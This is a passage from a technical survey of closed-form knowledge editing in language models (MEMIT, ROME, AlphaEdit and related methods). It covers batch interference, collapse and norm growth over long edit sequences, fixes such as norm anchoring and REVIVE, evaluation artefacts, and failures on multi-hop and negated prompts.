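Uncertainty also rose by 16–79% under IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Some of the increase after weight edits must therefore come from giving the model a fact that contradicts the rest of what it has learned, not from damage to a matrix, so a rise in $\Delta U$ does not directly measure failed protection. Unstable answers are still a problem for anyone who relies on the edited model, whatever causes them.

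*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the edited and unedited models more directly. It adds random noise to the word vectors of CounterFact prompts and feeds the same noisy input to the model before and after editing. The score is the cosine similarity between the two final hidden vectors, times 100, so an edit with no side effects would score 100. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 67.7 and MEMIT 65.3. On real prompts related to the edited facts, the gap was wider, 75.6 to 67.9. The noisy inputs cover far more of the space around a fact than a list of neighbouring questions can, but they don't correspond to actual sentences, and a shifted hidden vector doesn't always change the answer. The scores for real prompts are the safer guide, and they show a clear advantage for AlphaEdit, though its edits still changed the model's representations considerably.

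## What happens as edits accumulate

Maintaining a model with closed-form edits would take thousands of them, some applied together in batches and others one after another over months. Edits in a large batch interfere with one another, and those in a long sequence can also destroy the model's ability to use language.

### Interference within a batch

MEMIT's success rate can fall as more facts are edited in one batch, and the size of the drop varies by model. *EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counted an edit as successful only if the model wrote the new answer. On this test, MEMIT's success rate in Llama 2 fell from 98.5% for 200 facts to 90.0% for 500 and 86.8% for 1,000. In DeepSeek-7B it fell only from 99.5% to 97.8%. Batch size had seemed a minor limit in MEMIT's 2022 results, where GPT-J preferred the new answer for 98.9% of 10,000 facts, but that test did not require the model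 to write the answer.

MEMIT's formula shows how the facts get in each other's way. The change that the key of fact $i$ receives is

$$\Delta W k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = k_j^\top\left(KK^\top + \lambda C\right)^{-1}k_i.$$

Ideally, $\beta_{ii}$ would be one and all the other weights zero, so that each key received only its own residual. If two keys are similar, each also receives part of the other's residual, which does little harm unless the two residuals are very different. Dai and colleagues call this mismatch embedding misalignment. To measure it for one fact, they compute the cosine similarities between its key and every other key, and between its residual and every other residual, then calculate how far the two sets of similarities differ.

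The misalignment score identified fragile edits well. With 200 facts edited into Llama 2, putting five tokens of other text before the prompt lowered the average success rate to 84%, with 94% for the ten facts with the lowest misalignment and 46% for the ten with the highest. The score is less informative about whole batches. Total misalignment in Llama 2 rose from 79 for 200 facts to 554 for 1,000, mostly because the total sums over five times as many facts. DeepSeek-7B had a slightly higher total for 1,000 facts, 562, yet its success rate fell by less than two points.

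Dai and colleagues also prove an upper bound on each fact's error, but it is of little practical use because one of its terms, $|\beta_{ii}|\,\|r_i\|$, is large even when a fact receives exactly its own residual.

Their remedy changes the search for target values but keeps the least-squares step unchanged. The editor processes the facts in turn and penalises any residual whose similarities to earlier residuals don't match the similarities between the corresponding keys. With this change, about 90% of 10,000 edits succeeded in each of the six models they tested. This alignment helps little with several facts about one subject, because those facts still have to share nearly the same key and value.

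### A second edit in the two-dimensional example

The earlier example had two sampled keys, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a ROME edit for the key $k_1 = (1,1)$. That edit also moved the value for $(0,1)$ by $0.8\,r$. Suppose the editor notices this and makes a second edit to give $k_2 = (0,1)$ its original value back. The second residual is $-0.8\,r$, and ROME's input direction for this key is $(0,1)$. Together the two edits change the matrix by

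$$r\,(0.2,\,0.8) - 0.8\,r\,(0,\,1) = r\,(0.2,\,0).$$

The value for $k_2$ is again correct, but only 20% of the first edit's change remains, because ROME's formula protects the sampled keys and $k_1$ is not one of them.

The editor can protect the first edit by adding $k_1k_1^\top$ to $C$ before making the second. This changes the second edit's input direction to $(-0.2,\,1)$, and the first edit keeps 36% of its change. Giving $k_1k_1^\top$ more weight raises that share towards 100%. The editor can also solve for both edits together, which satisfies both exactly.

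| Procedure | Combined input direction | Share of the first edit kept | Change at $k_2$ | Disturbance of the sampled keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edit only | (0.20, 0.80) | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second edit, ignoring the first | (0.20, 0) | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Second edit, counting $k_1$ once | (0.36, 0) | 36% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Both edits solved together | (1, 0) | 100% | 0 | 4.00 |

The joint solution causes five times as much disturbance as the first edit alone, because it has to produce very different changes from two similar keys. If $k_2$ were also supposed to move by $r$, the input direction $(0,1)$ would satisfy both edits with a disturbance of only 1. The disturbance is also large because two exact edits use up both dimensions of a two-dimensional space, leaving no room to reduce it. Llama 3 has far more room, but 10,000 exact edits with independent keys would still use up 10,000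 of the 14,336 dimensions in one of its matrices.

### Collapse in long sequences

In a real model, a long sequence of edits can damage the whole model as well as weaken earlier edits. Fixing ROME's code prevented most of the collapses that followed a single edit, but long sequences still caused damage. In a 2024 paper, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described this as gradual and then catastrophic forgetting, in which earlier edits fade for a while before the model loses its edits, old knowledge and general abilities at nearly the same time.

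Several early remedies kept the editing formula and trimmed each update afterwards. RECT (2024) sets the smallest entries of the update to zero. PRUNE (2024) limits its largest singular values. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) found that failures coincided with large swings in how evenly the neurons' weight vectors were spread out. Its method, SPHERE, projects updates away from a core set of directions in the weights, and beat the best earlier method by 16.41% on average in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

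Trimming helps little when edits are made one at a time. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 one CounterFact fact at a time. MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT all collapsed at about 400 edits, while AlphaEdit lasted until about 4,000. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, a separate group, Liu and colleagues, added RECT, PRUNE, SPHERE and a fourth regulariser to a version of AlphaEdit that kept no record of earlier edits. Each delayed collapse by at most a few hundred edits, and stronger settings made the edits less successful.

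### Weights that grow with every edit

In 2025, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* reported that the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries) of the edited matrices in Llama 3 kept growing as edits accumulated. The paper's remedy, ENCORE, stops the target search early and adds a penalty on this norm to the least-squares problem, which still has a closed-form solution. ENCORE allowed 10,000 sequential edits without reducing performance on general benchmarks.

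Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain why the growth speeds up. They simplify ROME's update by replacing $C$ with the identity matrix. An edit then replaces the matrix's response along one direction and leaves the rest alone, so the squared norm loses the old value's contribution and gains the new one's:

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The weight matrix's norm grows whenever the target value vector is longer than the one it replaces. The measured squared lengths of both vectors rose roughly in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, but the target's rose faster. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm by about the same factor, slightly above one, so the norm grows exponentially. In Llama 3 and GPT-J edited with MEMIT, the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly. The usual cap on the target search probably contributes, because it limits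 the change to a fraction of the current vector's length, so the allowed change grows as the vector gets longer.

Under the same equation, the norm can fall when an edit replaces an inflated value with a shorter one. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, the norm swung sharply from one edit to the next, especially in GPT-J. A score measured at a single point in a sequence of edits can therefore be misleading.

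The remedy takes one line of code. Before editing, the researchers measure the typical length of target values in the original model. They rescale every later target to that length and keep its direction. As the matrix grows, the values being replaced get longer but the new ones don't, so further edits tend to shrink the matrix again. The table shows the results of editing all 20,877 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 one at a time. The scores compare two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%.

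| Model | Success rate | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| With norm anchoring | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |

Anchoring worked without weakening individual edits. In 1,000 separate single edits, it left MEMIT's success rate unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by one point. Performance on general language tests also held up over the whole sequence, except for a noticeable decline in recognising paraphrases. But locality remained poor, closer to chance than to the unedited model's score.

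Anchoring helped some methods much more than others. It delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500, and AlphaEdit's from 4,000 to beyond 21,000. A likely reason is that AlphaEdit includes the keys of earlier edits in its formula and MEMIT doesn't. Anchoring stops the feedback by keeping values at a normal length, but it doesn't stop new edits from overwriting old ones. The benefit also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit alone still had a success rate of 84.6% after the full sequence, and anchoring raised it only to 90.4%, with slightly lower generality.

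Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found a related safeguard in editors that compute updates from gradients instead of searching for a target value. The most durable of these editors rescale the inputs to each update using a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. One of them, UltraEdit, then solves a closed-form least-squares problem. Removing the rescaling caused immediate collapse. With it, earlier edits helped later ones by making the running statistics more accurate. Ma and colleagues prove that the updates then stay bounded and interfere less and less, but their proof assumes that the gradients drift more slowly as editing goes on. This assumption is plausible while the updates are under control, but it includes part of the stability that the proof is meant to explain.

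### Damage to the strongest directions

The size of a matrix says nothing about which of its functions an edit damages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, therefore looked at the directions in which the original weights act most strongly. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

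Each term detects one input direction $v_i$ and produces one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. When the researchers kept only the strongest terms in Llama 3's feed-forward matrices, which made up 5% of the sum of all $\sigma_i$, the model retained 62.6% of its original performance on four language-understanding tasks.

They then divided the terms into ten groups, from strongest to weakest, and added random noise of the same total size to the input directions of one group at a time. Noise in the top two groups did severe damage, while noise in the bottom three did almost none. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because each group makes up a tenth of the total strength, which means the top groups contain fewer directions and each direction receives more noise.

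Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. The edits' success rate and the model's general ability were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10, and were almost gone by round 20. Individual strong directions in the edited matrix gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. But the strong part of the matrix as a whole became sharply less similar to the original only after about round 15, several rounds after performance began to fall. The loss of these directions therefore probably did not start the decline, though it may well have contributed to the final collapse.

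After many edits, spectral damage and norm growth are hard to tell apart. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one edited matrix from about 106 to 20,947. After growing 200-fold, the matrix consists almost entirely of edits, so its strongest directions are almost certainly no longer the original ones.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, expresses each update in terms of the original directions and deletes every component that involves a strong input or output direction. It takes these directions from the weights, so unlike the protection terms in MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it needs no sample of text. With REVIVE, the norm of the GPT-J matrix rose only to 163. The next table shows results for Llama 3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits in rounds of 100. NSE is another method for sequential editing.

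| Method | Generality | Generality with REVIVE | Locality | Locality with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 84.6% | 48.1% | 62.2% |
| PRUNE | 55.7% | 69.5% | 48.6% | 54.8% |
| RECT | 54.9% | 80.0% | 50.6% | 63.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 90.1% | 52.3% | 60.2% |
| NSE | 44.4% | 92.3% | 86.1% | 65.7% |

All the methods except NSE gained on both measures. NSE did not gain on locality, probably because many of its edits had failed and so had not disturbed neighbouring facts. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance on general language tests. With AlphaEdit alone, performance on those tests collapsed after about 8,000 edits.

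### Making a sequence match a batch

Norm anchoring and REVIVE both limit the damage from adding updates together. Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, asked whether the updates could instead add up to the solution that batch editing would have given. For MEMIT's objective they can. Let $\Delta W_t$ be the total change after $t$ edits, and let $r_t = v_t - W_0k_t$ be the residual of edit $t$, measured on the original weights $W_0$. Starting from $A_0 = \lambda C$, the editor computes

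$$A_t = A_{t-1} + k_tk_t^\top, \qquad \Delta W_t = \Delta W_{t-1} + \left(r_t - \Delta W_{t-1}k_t\right)k_t^\top A_t^{-1}.$$

This calculation is known in engineering as recursive least squares. The matrix $A_t$ contains the keys of all earlier edits, so the calculation penalises changes to the values stored at those keys. The subtraction in the bracket accounts for the change that earlier edits already cause at the new key. After each step, the weights are the same as if the editor had solved for all the edits so far in one batch.

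Repeating MEMIT's ordinary update keeps neither record. Methods with history regularisation, such as AlphaEdit in its sequential form, add the earlier keys to the formula but, in Liu and colleagues' formulation, still leave out the subtraction. However, the bracket equals the target value minus the value that the edited matrix currently returns, so a residual measured on the current weights already includes the subtraction. In that case, the two updates are identical if they use the same keys and targets.

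The following table gives Liu and colleagues' worst-case limits on how fast the norm can grow. The last column shows their one-dimensional example, in which every key, including the preserved one, is 1 and every residual is $r$.

| Update | Worst-case growth | Total change in the example after $t$ edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | Linear | $t\,r/2$ | $5{,}000\,r$ |
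| With history regularisation | Logarithmic | $r\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{t+1}\right)$ | about $8.8\,r$ |
| Equivalent to a batch | Bounded | $t\,r/(t+1)$ | about $r$ |

In the example, an editor requests the same change 10,000 times. The total change should be about $r$, but the update without history adds another half of $r$ each time. An editor who measured the residual again after every step would see it shrink and avoid this overshoot. Growth is therefore linear only if the residuals stay large however much the editor has already written. The feedback that Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured produces such residuals, because each new search starts from values that earlier edits have lengthened.

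The proof assumes that keys and residuals have a maximum length. When a model is close to collapse, the residuals grow along with the weights, and Liu and colleagues give this as the reason growth exceeded their limits in some runs. The proof also assumes that the average of $kk^\top$ over the edits has no eigenvalue below some positive number, which is impossible until there are at least as many edits as entries in a key. For Llama 3, the logarithmic and constant limits therefore strictly apply only to sequences longer than 14,336 edits, but the experiments stopped at 10,000. Without this second assumption, a similar argument still shows that the batch-equivalent change grows no faster than the square root of the number of edits.

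Trimming updates cannot solve the problem in general, because under these limits the worst case grows at the same rate even with a regulariser that never enlarges an update. Growth in practice can be much slower. In the GPT-J test of REVIVE, a regulariser of this kind, the norm rose only from 154 to 163 between 2,000 and 10,000 edits.

### Ten thousand single edits on Qwen3

Liu and colleagues tested the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT by making 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable output.

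| CounterFact edits | Success rate | Generality | Locality | MMLU | Norm of layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 170 |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 212 |

The model did not collapse: its MMLU exam score fell by two points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, and its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 83.0% to 81.5%. The norm of layer 4 grew more slowly as editing went on, by 7 over the second thousand edits and by 3 over the last thousand. The norms of the other four edited layers grew less. On ZsRE, the success rate after 10,000 edits was 90.9% and generality was 84.5%.

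With MEMIT without history, the models tested lost most of their edits and much of their language ability within a few hundred edits. MEMIT with history regularisation lasted for thousands of edits, but in one run its norm shot up and its scores fell sharply at around 6,000.

A generality of 49% is poor, but accumulation explains little of it, since the figure was already only 54.4% after 1,000 edits. The locality of 8.8% is less bad than it looks, because the unedited model would probably score only about 21.6%. That was the locality in Llama 3 of SERAC, an editor that leaves the original weights untouched and had a success rate of zero, so its edits had no effect on the tested facts. An unedited model would score 100% by the usual definition of locality, but Liu and colleagues' results for other models show that their test must be stricter. It evidently compares the top prediction with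 the dataset's answer, which even the unedited model often doesn't give.

Against that baseline, locality held up well in Llama 3, where the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits. In GPT-J it scored 11.9%, compared with 12.5% for SERAC. Liu and colleagues give no such baseline for Qwen3, so their results don't show how much the first 1,000 edits reduced locality. After that, locality declined clearly but did not collapse, falling from 11.3% to 8.8%, a loss of more than a fifth of the remaining score.

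### Why short tests can show no collapse

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports a test that seems to contradict the results for MEMIT. ROME lost all its earlier edits and all locality within 25 sequential edits in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEMIT kept both perfectly in the same test on GPT-J. Singh had claimed that weight editing in general breaks down under repeated use, but now limits that claim to ROME.

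The narrower claim about ROME is reasonable for a test of this length, but the result doesn't show that MEMIT is safe in long sequences. MEMIT collapsed in Llama 3 at about 400 single edits. Exponential growth can look harmless for a long time. At 1% per edit, the squared norm would rise by only 28% after 25 edits. ROME's failure may also come from a coding error in its original program, since the corrected program lasted for thousands of edits in GPT-J.

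Longer tests also give conflicting results, partly because they count edits and not updates. Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 edits in 100 updates of 100 facts each, whereas Liu and colleagues made 10,000 updates. When facts share an update, the formula resolves the conflicts between them and prevents them from overwriting one another. On general language tests, Llama 3 held up for about 8,000 AlphaEdit edits when Zhang and colleagues applied them 100 at a time, but for only about 4,000 when Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied them one at a time. UltraEdit held up over 20,000 edits in 200 updates in tests by Ma and colleagues, but in the single-edit test by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the edited model preferred the new CounterFact answer only 60.1% of the time. Published limits are therefore hard to interpret without the batch size, the model and the scoring rule.

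### What better accounting leaves unsolved

The batch-equivalent results suggest that most of the collapse was avoidable. With the same objective and the same facts as in ordinary sequential editing, the model kept its language ability when the updates added up correctly, so the number of facts did not cause the collapse. Adding the updates correctly cannot prevent the fall in success rate from 98.8% to 91.3%, because true batch editing of the same 10,000 facts in Qwen3 also scored 91.3%. That fall comes from fitting so many facts into the same matrices with this objective.

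Rounding errors can make edits fail even when the formula is correct. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same update. Recalculating the total change from the original weights at every step matched the batch score exactly. Updating the weights step by step lowered success after 10,000 edits to 88.2%, and updating the inverse of $A_t$ step by step as well lowered it to 81.2%. The last method trades accuracy for speed. It finished 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in about nine hours, compared with 15 to 18 for MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit.

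The guarantee also requires every key and residual to stay fixed, which the editor can ensure by computing them on the original model. It covers one edited layer, or several layers that each have a separate objective. The exact equivalence fails for MEMIT's usual procedure, because changing layer 4 alters the keys and residuals at layer 5. When Liu and colleagues applied their update to that procedure, with targets from the original model, success on CounterFact was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for the batch version. Finding each target on the current, edited model raised CounterFact success to 93.8%. This method also beat the batch version on ZsRE, by 98.3% to 91.3%.

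Some facts are also harder to insert than others, because MEMIT makes less of the intended change for keys in heavily used directions. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) weaken the penalty for hard edits and strengthen it for easy ones. They also block changes along the directions that account for most of the variation in a sample of keys. They report high success and locality over 10,000 edits in batches of 1, 20 and 200. Every earlier method they tested collapsed or degraded badly in at least one of those settings, even with a record of past edits.

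The largest remaining problem is probably damage to neighbouring facts. Norm anchoring, and REVIVE with MEMIT, kept Llama 3 from collapsing over long sequences of edits, but its locality on the test that compares two answers still fell from about 90% to between 60% and 62%. The model wrote fluently and gave the new answers, but it had switched from the right answer to the wrong one on more than a quarter of the neighbouring prompts. The batch-equivalent update may do better, since it stayed close to the untouched model on the stricter test, but Liu and colleagues do not report the score needed for a direct comparison.

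## Whether the model uses an edited fact

An edited model can complete a sentence with the new answer, which is all the success rate measures, and still rely on the old answer elsewhere. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this, in which an edit changes the location of the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai, from the United Arab Emirates to Spain. A model that treated this as true would also give answers consistent with the edit to the other prompts below.

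| Prompt | Right answer after the edit | What happens at the edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The Burj Khalifa is located in … | Spain | The key appears, and the edit takes effect |
| The tallest building in Spain is the … | Burj Khalifa | The name is missing, so the key does not appear |
| Which country is the tallest building in the world located in? | Spain | The name is missing, and the model may think of the tower too late |
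| The Burj Khalifa is not located in … | Anything but Spain | The key appears, and the edit pushes towards "Spain" |
| Tell me which country to visit if I want to see the Burj Khalifa. | Spain | A slightly different key appears |

The edit acts only in its own layer, where an input vector $q$ receives only the share $a^\top q$ of the intended change. The input direction $a$ depends on the key for "Burj Khalifa". A prompt about Spain's tallest building produces a key for "Spain", so the edit hardly changes the layer's output.

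The negated prompt has the opposite problem. The vector at "Khalifa" cannot depend on later words, so the edit adds the same residual $r$ whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". The "not" can affect the output only through the later layers.

### The plain answer in ordinary use

Even on the first prompt in the table, edits are less reliable than published success rates suggest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* tested this with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. The researchers edited models to correct their wrong answers, then scored the same edits in two ways.

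One question is who the photographer Grete Stern married, and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose the edited model would begin its answer with "Walter". Under teacher forcing, the scoring program still puts "Horacio" in the model's input. If the model then predicts "Coppola", it gets half the marks, even though its own answer would have been wrong. The usual procedure also cuts the output to the length of the right answer, so a model that wrote "Horacio Coppola" and then named a different husband would get full marks.

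In the more realistic test, instructions came before the question, the model wrote until it stopped on its own, and another language model judged the whole answer. The table shows success rates for single edits to Llama 3. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE store edits in added components.

| Method | QAEdit, usual scoring | QAEdit, free writing | CounterFact, usual scoring | CounterFact, free writing |
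|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 100.0% | 91.6% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 80.7% | 21.2% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 100.0% | 0.8% |

The study reports an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. That average covers six methods on Llama 2, and GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%) lower it. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Models edited with GRACE or WISE often gave the right answer and then added something false, which the usual scoring cuts off. Closed-form edits succeeded more often, but around a third of those made to Llama 3 still failed on QAEdit.

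Teacher forcing and truncating the output to the reference answer's length inflated scores the most. Adding instructions before the question lowered ROME's success rate in Llama 3 only from 98.5% to 93.0% when nothing else changed. On reworded CounterFact prompts, realistic scoring raised ROME's score in Llama 3 from 42.2% to 49.1%. The large losses came with repeated editing, where the average success rate was about 10% after 1,000 sequential edits.

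### Reversals and two-step questions

Researchers began to test the consequences of edits systematically in 2023. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the changes to related facts that should follow an edit, and a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. Editing methods often failed, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. Of the benchmark's six kinds of test, models did worst on the two that involve two-step questions, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024). *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical generalisation as the hardest. This kind tests facts that follow from the meaning of a relation. For example, if A is married to B, then B is married to A.

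*MQuAKE* (2023) focused on multi-step questions. With real-world updates to GPT-J, every method except fine-tuning achieved almost perfect recall of the edited facts, but the edited models did much worse on multi-step questions than the original model. Scores rose substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning. This may be because the edit responds to a key, which appears once the model has written "Burj Khalifa" and the name is part of its input.

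He and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME and tested it on questions it had to answer immediately. For 240 questions, they edited the first fact in the chain, for example by making the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, so that the country with the tallest building became France. For another 359, they edited the second fact, for example by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain.

| Edited layers | Two-step accuracy, first fact edited | Two-step accuracy, second fact edited | Direct question about the edited second fact | Locality on CounterFact |
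|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 91.6% | 17.0% |

After the first fact in a two-fact chain was edited at layer 5, GPT-J correctly answered 92.5% of direct questions about that fact and 90.8% about the other, but it combined the two correctly only 28.3% of the time. Some of that gap reflects GPT-J's limited ability to reason without writing out the steps, rather than a fault in the edit.

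The two columns of two-step scores move in opposite directions because the model handles the steps in order. Earlier research found that models identify the intermediate subject (here, the building) in early layers and look up the fact about it in later ones. An edit to the second fact at layer 5 comes too soon if the model has not yet identified the building. He et al. call this "hopping too late". An edit at layer 20 is better timed but fails on most rewordings, probably because the subject's key varies more with the surrounding words in later layers.

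The researchers tried to fix this by putting a copy of the edit in several layers. With six copies, average two-step accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the improvement came from questions where the second fact was edited. The right answer to those questions is the edited answer, so a model that produced "Spain" too readily would score well, which makes the improvement less convincing. When the right answer differed from the edited answer, because the edited fact was about the Eiffel Tower and the right answer was France, six copies did slightly worse than one. Locality on CounterFact also fell to 17.0%, and the model's text became repetitive. The researchers computed each copy as if it were the only one, so together the copies can apply the intended change several times over.

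In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of overproduction with harder questions. Their benchmark has 11,924 questions, many involving lists. One question is where the films *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were both made. An edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations for *Christine*, so the correct answer changes from Los Angeles alone to Los Angeles and San Francisco. The score averages how often the model adds the new items and how often it keeps the old ones that still apply.

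| Model | ROME, 1 edit | MEMIT, 1 edit | ROME, 100 edits | MEMIT, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3% | 22.4% | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16.1% | 19.1% | 1.3% | 17.1% |

Even these low scores are partly inflated. Cheng and colleagues read individual answers and found that edited models repeated the new information in response to almost any related question, which raised the rate of correctly added items. This repetition did not raise MEMIT's score in Llama 3.1. After one edit, the model kept 33.2% of the old items and added only 4.9% of the new ones.

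Editing methods have been known to struggle with reversed facts since MEMIT, which needs a separate edit for each direction. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer methods and larger models avoid this problem, using AlphaEdit and multiple-choice questions on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. As the amount of editing data grew, accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell, while answers to reversed questions hardly changed. They conclude that the edited models hold contradictory versions of the same fact. This fits the mechanism, but the measurements support it only weakly, because many of the accuracies are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

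### Negation and true-or-false questions

A model could fail a two-step question because the question is hard, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used very simple tests in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They made 2,000 edits in rounds of 100 with each of nine methods, on four datasets and two models. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. After the edit, they gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counted how often it continued with "English", the one clearly wrong answer.

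They also ran the reverse experiment, in which the editor inserted the statement that Darrieux's native language is *not* English and the test sentence ended in "is". A model that had learned the statement should not complete the test sentence with "English" here either.

The table shows how often models gave the edited answer. The last column shows their accuracy on a separate test, in which they judged whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true.

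| Method | CounterFact, "is" (Llama 3) | CounterFact, "is not" (Llama 3) | CounterFact, negated edit, "is" (Llama 3) | WikiCounterfact, "is not" (Llama 3) | True-or-false accuracy, CounterFact (Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 6.2% | 37.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% | 4.2% | 31.2% |
| EMMET | 97.0% | 76.7% | 84.6% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| RECT | 98.4% | 69.2% | 81.0% | 5.0% | 35.2% |
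| PRUNE | 97.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 5.4% | 32.7% |
| PMET | 97.0% | 76.0% | 86.4% | 7.2% | 28.7% |
| AdaEdit | 97.4% | 76.3% | 86.4% | 8.0% | 29.9% |
| NAMET | 98.4% | 70.2% | 81.4% | 6.2% | 36.3% |
| MEMIT-LTI | 97.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% | 5.4% | 28.2% |

On CounterFact, adding "not" to the prompt removed less than a third of the edited answers under every method. The results were worse on ZsRE, where Llama 3 still gave the edited answer to at least 83% of the negated prompts. Inserting a denial had almost the same effect as inserting an assertion, because the target search looks for a vector that promotes "English" whether the prompt ends in "is" or "is not".

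Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the conflict between precise edits and full meaning is built into the approach. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, a tiny change to a model's input that produces a chosen output without changing the input's meaning. An editing method also searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. Its examples show when the model should say "English" but never when it shouldn't, so a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" meets the method's objective as well as real knowledge would. A model that uses this shortcut also passes the usual tests, because they contain no cases where the edited answer is wrong for the edited subject.

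The evidence is stronger for the diagnosis than for this last claim. A search that also penalised "English" after "is not" might find a value that later layers process as a fact about Darrieux, as they presumably did with the original value for French. The least-squares formula would install the new value in the same way.

The claim that every method collapses on every dataset is also too broad. On WikiCounterfact, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts, compared with 65–78% of ordinary prompts. The tests with negated edits did show a problem on this dataset, with rates of 34–56%.

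Some of the failure may not come from editing. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that even unedited models often misjudge negated text as containing false information. Using AlphaEdit to edit 1,000 negated facts into the models improved their judgments only slightly. The fairest baseline for the Darrieux test would be how often an unedited model completes "is not" with "French".

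The low scores on the true-or-false test are harder to explain away, because guessing would give 50% and all nine methods scored between 27% and 37% on CounterFact. The edited models usually failed to judge a statement true even when they would have completed it with the edited answer. On WikiCounterfact, the scores were 13–19%. But each statement contains the edited answer, so the correct response is always "true", and a model that tends to answer "true" would score well whether or not the edit had worked. That may explain why EMMET scored 74.1% on the true-or-false test for *MQuAKE* questions, although the model gave the edited answer to only 38.2% of the ordinary prompts.

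Edited models can also contradict themselves within one answer. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dissonance" for cases where a model states the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it.

### Instructions and the covariance trap

People usually give a model questions or instructions, while most edits use the beginning of a statement. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu et al.) studies why an edit can work for the statement but fail for the instruction when a subject has several edited facts, such as a company with a new chief executive and a new headquarters.

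Let $k$ be the subject's key in the statement and $\tilde k$ its key in the instruction, with $\delta = \tilde k - k$. The activation deviation is the difference in what the edit adds to the two values:

$$D = \|\Delta W\,\tilde k - \Delta W\,k\| = \|\Delta W\,\delta\|.$$

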